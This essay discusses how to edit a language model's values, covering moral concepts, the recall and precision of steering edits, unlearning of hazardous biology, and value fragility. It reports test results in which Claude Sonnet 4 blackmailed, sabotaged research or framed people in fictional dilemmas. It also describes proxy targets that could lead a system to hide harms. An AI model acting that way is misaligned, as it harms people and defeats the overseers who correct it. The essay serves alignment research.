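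She could use *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) to get a rough idea of what her list of thick concepts leaves out. Its annotators used a separate label, "thin morality", for texts that make a moral judgement without clearly referring to any of six moral domains, such as a remark that someone is "a good guy". If many of these texts fit none of her thick concepts, the list might have gaps. But some writers don't give their reasons, so she would need to look at what the person being judged had done.

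A thin concept is also useful for revising the list of thick values. Williams imagines a "hypertraditional" society whose members use thick concepts and never reflect on them. They can know that a boy has the quality their word names, but they would need a more general concept to ask whether they are right to admire it. A model with only a list of thick values would similarly have no way to assess whether chastity belonged on it. But a model that could use "good" to revise the list might drop honesty as well as chastity, so the engineer would have to decide whether "good" or the list should take precedence.

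Elstein and Hurka's analysis of justice suggests a way to limit such revisions. They take "distributively just" to mean, roughly, that a distribution is good because of certain features of how things are shared out, without specifying which features. An engineer could similarly require a model to give weight to how benefits are shared, and let it learn from people which ways of sharing are fair. The model could then revise its judgment about equal pay and still give weight to fairness. The engineer would still have to list the types of consideration in advance, and the list would leave out any wrong that belonged to none of them.

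## Breadth against precision when choosing what to edit

Editing more concepts covers more kinds of wrongdoing, but each added concept may also change behaviour that was fine. An edit's recall is the share of value-relevant situations that it affects, and its precision is the share of affected situations that are value-relevant. An edit to "good" would probably have high recall but low precision, since it might also change how a model judges grammar. An edit to "poisoning" would probably have high precision but low recall.

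### A thousand requests

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an engineer wants a model to stop helping people hurt others. She tests three edits to the model on 1,000 requests, 200 of which involve harm, and counts the answers each edit changes.

| Edit | Harmful requests affected | Other requests affected | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad direction | 190 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
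| One narrow latent | 40 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Ten latents | 150 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The best edit depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss costs m and a side effect costs s, the total costs are:

broad direction: 10m + 160s

narrow latent: 160m + 2s

ten latents: 50m + 15s

Editing the broad direction is best when a miss is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a side effect. The ten latents are best from there until a side effect is about 8.5 times as bad as a miss. Beyond that the narrow latent is best, though past 20 times she would do better not to edit the model at all. Helping someone make a nerve agent is far worse than needlessly refusing a chemistry student, so she should accept many side effects to prevent that kind of harm, but not to prevent white lies in thank-you notes.

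Harmful requests are probably much rarer in ordinary use than one in five. Suppose only 20 requests in 1,000 involve harm, and each edit still affects the same proportion of harmful and harmless requests. Recall stays the same, but the broad direction now affects 19 harmful requests and 196 harmless ones, so its precision drops from 0.54 to 0.09, while that of the ten latents drops to about 0.45. The broad direction is now the better choice only if a miss is more than about 44 times as bad as a side effect. A broad edit will therefore look more precise on a test set with many harmful examples than it will be in use.

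Small tests are also unreliable for narrow edits. A random sample of 100 original requests would include only about four that the narrow latent affects, too few to estimate its precision. She would also have to read the 190 answers, not just count them, because a changed answer isn't always better.

### Good detectors can be bad edits

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that how well a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to an edit's recall and precision. They studied two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the published labels of SAE latents and had a language model write 144 training examples per concept.

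They measured detection by AUROC. For steering, another model judged whether each answer included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read fluently (f), with a score from 0 to 2 for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore gets nothing. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the test instructions and scored the other half.

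| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe detected concepts almost as well as the difference in means but steered less than half as well. Using labelled examples to choose the latents greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. An engineer therefore has to measure recall and precision on the behaviour of the edited model. She also has to watch the strength of the edit, because stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well with every method.

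AxBench compares methods more than it compares broad targets with narrow ones. Every method had the same target in each comparison, and Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels lean towards concepts tied to single tokens and miss more abstract ones. The fact that difference in means outperformed SAEs is therefore no reason to prefer a broad target.

Bad labels also caused some of the SAEs' poor performance. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled latents by matching them to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent that fires on nearly all baseball posts, but also on many others, may represent sport in general, while one that fires only on baseball posts but misses most of them may represent something narrower, such as a league. A good match needs both high recall and high precision, but they got much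 better labels by weighting precision more heavily. Their score counts the false-alarm rate 999 times as heavily as the miss rate, as if each tag applied to one post in a thousand.

Steering with these latents, each at its own strength, came close to the LoRA result in AxBench but was still worse than prompting. Simpler labels explain some of the gain, since prompting improved too, but they alone wouldn't explain why steering nearly caught up with prompting at including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering with latents a form of "controlled damage", better suited to research than to products. They tested topics, not values, and mislabelling a value could do more harm than mislabelling a topic.

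### Removing hazardous biology

An older experiment more directly compared one latent with many. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and, to exclude lucky guesses, kept only those a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 questions for the older model, Gemma 2B.

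In that model, they first tried a single latent that fires on text about evolution and natural selection. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect. Setting it to about −20 wherever it fired changed the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the model's score on unrelated questions did not drop even at −30. The edit worked on 19 of the 24 orderings of that question's answer choices.

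To cover more topics, the researchers picked groups of latents in Gemma 2 2B. They discarded any latent that fired too often on Wikipedia text, then ranked the rest by how often they fired on text about hazardous biology. In effect, the first step protects precision and the second raises recall. Editing 10 latents harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web text less than editing 20 or 50. The number of latents made no clear difference on unrelated multiple-choice questions.

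They also compared these edits with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method. When both removed a similar amount of hazardous knowledge, the SAE edits did more damage on the unrelated questions but seemed to do less on web text, so which method looked more precise depended on the test of side effects.

Neither test was very demanding. The unrelated questions covered American history, geography, computer science and human ageing, and Farrell and colleagues claim only that editing single latents has minimal side effects outside biology. A latent for natural selection must fire on much harmless biology, so the edited model might answer questions about Darwin's finches badly. A better test of precision would use harmless cases that resemble the target, such as questions about how vaccines work. For a value edit against cruelty, these would include a dentist drilling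 a tooth and a harsh but fair review.

To separate where an edit acts from what it does there, the researchers ran a control that kept the chosen latents as triggers but replaced their directions with random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the edit removed much less knowledge and did more damage. In Gemma 2B, it worked as well as before, so the latents in that model mattered mainly as triggers. An engineer could likewise use narrow latents to decide when to apply a broad direction.

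### Narrow edits to harm and refusal

The comparisons that involve harm mostly concern refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, but that steering with any of them had much the same effect. Editing with a narrow direction can still be imprecise, since in this study refusals of harmless prompts rose along with refusals of harmful ones.

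*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) got more selective results by switching off SAE latents. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the latents closest to one refusal direction mainly reduced refusals in that direction's category. The two findings may be compatible. Suppose two kinds of refusal have the directions (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the first entry is common to all refusals. Adding either direction raises the first entry, which might be enough to make the model refuse anything. Removing latents that represent only the second entry would not affect refusals with the direction (3, 0, 1). If this explanation is right, subtracting narrow features could be more precise than adding them.

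In the same study, a simple count of refusals would miss a side effect. When the prompt was about the model itself, adding the direction for harmful requests did not stop the model from refusing, but the refusals began to sound like warnings about dangerous content. Words typical of such warnings rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while adding random directions gave about 1 to 2.

An edit can also change a model's judgement with little effect on what it does. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) steered three models on harmless prompts with the category-specific part of each of 11 harm directions. In Qwen, the part specific to hate and harassment raised the rate at which the model judged prompts harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals 1 percent of the time. The part specific to illegal activity raised harmful judgements by 5.1 points but caused refusals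 7.1 percent of the time. The adult-content part caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. An engineer therefore can't assume that an edit's recall for judgements, or its recall in another model, will match its recall for actions in her own model.

The most direct comparison of one broad vector with several narrow ones comes from image generation. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) used safety directions from language models to steer an image generator. Compared with one broad vector, separate vectors for each category of unsafe image gave a better balance between blocking those images and following the prompt. The strongest blocking usually came from an "oracle" version, which presumably is given the right category for each prompt. Weighting all the categories equally gave a more moderate result. Some of the advantage of narrow edits may therefore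 depend on knowing which one to apply.

Evidence from language models is thinner, since neither Shah and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues clearly separated the effects of broad and narrow edits.

### How far alignment training carries over

Companies have tried to change models' values through training much more often than through editing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give an unusually detailed account of what carried over from training. They tested Anthropic models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases.

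Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the assistant's answers also included ethical reasoning, and to about 1 percent with a larger dataset of 85 million tokens. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

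In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has no chance to blackmail anyone. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like data, and the resulting model did best overall in the audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 percent.

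Ethical reasoning in the training data probably doesn't explain the wider effect on its own, since the best test-like data also contained it. The difference between the training situations and the test may have mattered too. The experiments are better evidence about recall than about precision, because they mostly count misbehaviour, and a model could score well by lecturing people who didn't need it.

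The effect of training can depend on which character the model is playing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about Claude's values also answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. An edit could likewise work on the assistant but not on the other characters the model can play.

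Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is fairly pessimistic about such training, writing that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general remark by someone who leads research on Claude's internals, rather than the result of one experiment, but he made it seven months after the success with ethical advice.

Training against some narrow failures also works outside the setting where the method was developed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they largely preserved general ability. They beat the methods of 28 experienced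 researchers who had up to eight hours each.

These results are easier to reconcile if the breadth of a concept is separate from the range of situations in which an edit works. Training against deception might reduce it in emails, code and conversation without making the model any kinder. A model trained on office dilemmas might blackmail, sabotage and frame people less, but only in stories about offices. An engineer who picks a broad concept could therefore still get an edit that works in few situations.

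### Why training is an imperfect guide to edits

Training changes many weights at once, and different internal changes can produce the same behaviour. The advice conversations might have strengthened one broad concept of good, a hundred narrow concepts, or the character of a thoughtful adviser. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the mechanism behind several of their findings.

When a behaviour fails to carry over to new settings, the reason is just as ambiguous. A model might have a broad concept of harm but learn to act on it only when a prompt looks like a fictional office drama, so its behaviour would look narrow. Editing the concept might not help, because the fault would be in what triggers its use.

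If one change during fine-tuning makes the model's answers worse on the training data, later steps can compensate. Steering by adding a vector at a set strength has no such correction, which may be one reason fine-tuning did so much better than most steering methods in AxBench.

A researcher could connect the two kinds of evidence by comparing a model's activations before and after the advice training. She would split the change into two parts, one along the direction that moral concepts share and one containing the rest, then add each part separately to the original model's activations. If the shared part alone improved audit results as much as the training did, a broad edit would probably be enough. If only the other part helped, the training must have worked through something other than the shared direction.

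### One level, several or whichever tests best

The simplest option is to edit at one level. Editing a broad direction makes sense when missing a case would be disastrous and side effects are tolerable, as with requests for help with weapons. If the fault is well defined and the engineer mostly wants to leave the rest of the model unchanged, it makes sense to edit a narrow latent instead.

She could also combine levels. In the first example, suppose that she edits the ten latents and adds the broad direction only where a request scores very high on it. If this reaches another 30 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, the combined edit affects 180 harmful requests and 35 harmless ones, for a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.84. It does less total harm than any of the three original edits when a miss is between about 0.7 and 12.5 times as bad as a side effect. But some requests would get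 both edits, and the extra strength could make those answers worse.

The third option is to choose an edit based on test results. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) does this for edits meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers choose the steering strength with the largest gap between how often the model helps with those requests and how often it helps with truly harmful ones. They then check whether the model still refuses harmful requests when jailbreaks are added. To test a value edit, an engineer could hold out whole kinds of wrong, such as every example of betrayal, and whole kinds of situation. She would also need many near misses.

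Testing seems the best of the three options, since the other two depend on costs and error rates that she would have to measure anyway. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. Choosing among hundreds of possible edits by their test scores could have a similar effect, so she would need a final set of cases that played no part in the choice. She would also need people to agree on which cases belong in that set, because those who disagree about whether equal pay is fair will get different recall figures for the same edit.

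## What an edit misses when its target is only part of a value

According to a long-standing argument in AI safety, an edit with low recall, which leaves some wrongs untouched, can be much worse than no edit at all. If a system pursues part of a value hard enough, it may sacrifice whatever its target leaves out. An engineer might do less damage with a complete target that the system pursues weakly than with a partial one that it pursues well.

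### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future could preserve nearly every human value and still be worth almost nothing. His main example is boredom, the dislike of repetition. A powerful mind with every human value except this one might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about, and so produce the thrill of discovery without any discoveries. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this serious, though not that every omission would be. In a companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, he listed qualities whose individual loss would destroy most of the future's value, with sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top.

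A mind that lacked only boredom would treat variety as a waste, because a new experience is usually a little less good, by its remaining values, than the best one. Yudkowsky argues that most minds in a changing world would explore only for as long as it was useful, then go back to the best option they had found. This is his reply to the objection that such minds have to keep exploring, and so would develop something like boredom anyway. The objection also applies to few other values. Sympathy for people who can't affect a powerful system, for example, may not be useful to it in the way that curiosity is.

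### Values about things no one observes

A target can also be incomplete because it covers only what people notice. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth points out that people care about the real state of the world, including parts they will never see, such as whether a stranger is happy or a smile is genuine. But they think about these things using concepts from their own picture of the world, and some of those concepts may not refer to anything. For example, someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts may not exist. An AI that tries to serve people's values has to work out what in the world, if anything, each of their concepts refers to.

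In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide that the pictures don't show, so she doesn't rank it low. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that she objects to news reports of mass graves. A system with that target would have a reason to hide killings, which makes it worse than a system that cared only slightly about preventing them.

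An engineer who looks for a model's concept of harm has a similar problem. All her examples are texts that describe a harm or make it easy to infer, so she can't use them to distinguish harm from harm that someone has reported. She has to hope that the model learned the concept of harm itself. Wentworth gives some reason for hope. He argues that even an alien could recognise the pattern that "tree" refers to, because examining one tree tells it about others. His later retargeting proposal relies on the same hope.

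### Strong optimisation and trade-offs

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when an incomplete target makes things worse. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the system's target includes only some of them. They prove that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute outside the target will be at its minimum, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes in the target.

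Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of the site is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The target includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the site starts with high diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

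| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Early | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Target maximised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The incomplete target helps at first, because revenue and engagement start so low. If the system keeps optimising, the site ends up worse than it started. A system that aimed at all four attributes but stopped early would do better, at 18.8. A system with the incomplete target would also do better if it stopped at the same point, so the damage comes from combining a partial target with strong optimisation.

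The general proof assumes that nobody intervenes, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and that some missing attribute can fall very low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system can still help if it leaves the missing attributes unchanged. It can also help if people keep updating its target to the attributes that currently matter most, as long as it doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

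Of the argument's premises, strong optimisation fits today's edits least well. Steering with a vector doesn't make a model search for plans that score highly on the concept. If the vector covers only half of "harm", the model will probably behave as before in the other half. The argument applies much better when an engineer has retargeted a model's search. Even then, she could weaken the optimisation with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top share of its options instead of taking the best one.

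An edit can also go wrong when its target includes every part of a value but gives the parts the wrong weights. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of a system that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and let satisfaction fall to nothing. They prove that a similar mistake can lead to any outcome in which no attribute can rise without another falling, including the one that people like least. The result responds to the philosopher Sven Neth, who objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered only targets with missing attributes. So if an engineer builds a target from many latents, a bad set of weights could do as much harm as a missing latent. But the proof shows only that such targets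 exist, not how often training or editing would produce one.

### Whether the missing parts come along

In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace discusses how fragile value really is as part of the counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk. One reason to doubt that value is fragile is that its parts may be linked inside a model. The directions for different moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B had a mean cosine of 0.26, so moving the activations by 1 along the direction for care moves them by about 0.26 along the direction for fairness. An engineer who strengthened care but forgot fairness would still strengthen fairness a little. Emergent misalignment suggests that the links in behaviour can be stronger.

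These links may not hold under strong optimisation. A well-run website probably does better than a badly run one on all four of its designers' attributes, so revenue and well-being may rise together across ordinary sites. But once a site has no inefficiencies left to fix, it can raise revenue only by making something else worse. So the same two attributes can be positively correlated among ordinary options and negatively correlated among the best ones. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. A 2021 follow-up to Wentworth's post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, takes the law to mean that an approximate version of human values is "almost never good enough".

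That seems too strong for a chatbot that answers questions, where a partial concept with some positive side effects could be a clear improvement. But for a system that searches for the plan with the highest score, a cosine of 0.26 isn't very reassuring. The reply would be much stronger if the model had one broad concept that already included fairness, because then the target wouldn't be incomplete.

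### Refusal and moral judgement in OLMo-3

No one seems to have installed part of a value as a model's goal and compared the result with installing the whole value. The closest measurement is of a decision models already make, which is whether to refuse a request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether that decision depends on the same moral content as the model's judgements of right and wrong.

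The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and 42 pairs of similar requests, 23 from a first run and 19 from a replication. For example, one request might ask for help embezzling from an employer and the other for help keeping the employer's accounts honestly. Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching, which replaces activations from one request with those from the other. The study measured how far this moved the model along a "refusal" direction at the last token before its reply. It measured moral judgement along a second direction at the same token, from disapproval to approval.

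The next step was to swap only the moral part of the activations. Comparing moral texts with neutral ones gave 16 directions, ranked by how much of the variation in the differences each accounted for. If a and a′ are the activations for the two requests, and Pₖ projects onto the first k directions, the restricted patch adds Pₖ(a′ − a) instead of the full difference a′ − a. The share of the effect that remains is

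R(k) = effect of the patch restricted to k directions / effect of the full patch

| Moral directions swapped | Share of effect on refusal | Share of effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Swapping random directions had almost no effect. Swapping more moral directions beyond the third kept increasing the effect on judgement but not on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as swapping all 16 moral directions. OLMo-3 therefore seems to represent moral content that affects its judgements but has little influence on whether it refuses.

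The sample is too small to establish the size of the gap. In a related comparison, Reblitz-Richardson estimated it at 0.21, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and calculated that settling it would take about 140 pairs. The study relies instead on the plateau in the refusal figures. With 16 directions, the interval for refusal is 0.13 to 0.41, well below the 0.66 for judgement, but with three directions it is 0.14 to 0.48, which includes the 0.46 for judgement. Every run also used the same set of pairs for the judgement figures, so the replication didn't retest them.

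The conclusion that refusal depends on perceived harm also leaves a lot unexplained. The harm direction reproduced only a third of the full effect, and about three quarters of that effect came from outside the 16 moral directions. Most of it may have come from the wording of the requests, or from aspects of harm that a single direction doesn't capture. The experiment also measured shifts inside the model, not actual refusals.

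The other models gave different results:

| Model | Refusal | Judgement | Harm direction alone, on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In Llama, refusal depended on moral content about as broadly as judgement did. Reblitz-Richardson measured this at layer 12, which seems to come before the point where Llama's refusal is determined. At the same layer, OLMo-3's figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a much smaller gap than in the main experiment. Qwen's refusals seemed to depend on more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether they depended on moral content as broadly as judgement did.

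The study did no patching on the fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B. While that model reasoned about a request, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. This suggests its refusals are mostly about harm, but a cosine can't show what causes them.

An engineer who looked for OLMo-3's values by studying what makes it refuse might find only part of them. The same method would probably turn up something much broader in Llama, so she couldn't assume that a result from one model holds in another.

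### How a fragment can pass for the whole

A direction can look complete because the examples used to find it were unrepresentative. Reblitz-Richardson found only one dominant moral direction in a dataset of short stories about people's actions. Adding fables and everyday moral judgements gave three distinct directions. To check for this, an engineer can leave out one source at a time and measure how much of its direction lies in the space spanned by the other sources' directions. In OLMo-3, this share of the direction's length was 0.52 to 0.64 for the three moral sources, compared with 0.14 for the refusal direction. But it was 0.51 for a direction that represents the speaker's voice, so a high score doesn't guarantee the direction is moral.

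The check can also fail if she runs it at the wrong token. At the last token before the reply, the moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47, and more than one in twenty random directions would score higher, so a low score there wouldn't show that anything was missing.

If an edit targets a latent, feature absorption can leave gaps in what the latent detects. A researcher can look for these gaps among the harmful cases that a good probe catches and the latent misses.

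A direction meant to detect a broad concept can also end up detecting mainly the narrower concept that dominates the examples. Suppose that 90 percent of an engineer's examples of harm involve violence and 10 percent involve fraud. If every harm shares (1, 0, 0), violence adds (0, 1, 0) and fraud adds (0, 0, 1), the average difference from harmless text is (1, 0.9, 0.1). Taking the dot product with this direction gives violence a score of 1.9 and fraud a score of 1.1. A threshold of 1.5 would miss every fraud but still have 90 percent recall on her examples. Measuring recall separately for each kind of harm would reveal the missed fraud, and using equal numbers of violence and fraud examples would give both the same score.

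A researcher can also test whether the narrower concept explains the effect of the broader one. Reblitz-Richardson did this for Llama, where harm might have explained the apparently broad result. A single harm direction covered only 3.6 percent of the moral content that drove refusal. Four harm directions covered 21 percent, no more than the 24 percent covered by four sentiment directions. Harm alone therefore doesn't seem to explain Llama's result.

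A contrast between two wrongs, such as poisoning and unfair dismissal, can remove the part of the value they share. The engineer can detect this by testing whether the direction still separates each wrong from a closely matched harmless case. If she compares two directions, she should build them from different examples. In GPT-OSS, the refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977 at the end of the user's request, but they were built from overlapping contrasts, so the figure is weak evidence about the model.

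### Cases no one thought to include

The check on contrasts can work even if the engineer has overlooked some kinds of wrong, because a few harmless comparisons are enough to show that the common part is missing. The other checks depend on her list of cases. If none of her sources mentions betrayal, leaving each one out in turn won't reveal the gap. A probe trained on the same examples may miss betrayal as the latent does, and she won't think to measure recall for it.

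Random sampling can turn up cases that she didn't list, but it will usually miss rare ones. If she finds no errors in 1,000 random cases, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.3 percent. A strong search could still find any remaining errors and choose plans that exploit them. Cross and colleagues prove that if a test allows any error rate above zero, some target will pass it and still give the highest score to the worst possible state of the world.

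Their simplest example has two trains approaching a junction with four possible switch settings. A target could agree with people about three settings and give the highest score to the fourth, which makes the trains crash. It would pass any test that allowed one error in four. With more switches, the number of settings grows exponentially, so a single disastrous setting is a much smaller share of them. The researchers admit that their general proof uses unnatural targets, which copy human values everywhere except near the worst state.

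An engineer could use the search itself to look for cases she missed, by having the system list its highest-scoring plans without carrying them out and asking people to read them. People would then be checking the plans where a missing value could do the most damage. She could also look for plans that score well on the target but that the model, when asked, judges to be wrong. The OLMo-3 result gives some reason to think this would work, since a model may represent a moral problem that has little effect on one of its decisions. This second check would fail if the model's judgement left out the same value as the target. Human readers could also miss a harm that a plan's description left out, as the pictures in Wentworth's example left out the genocide.
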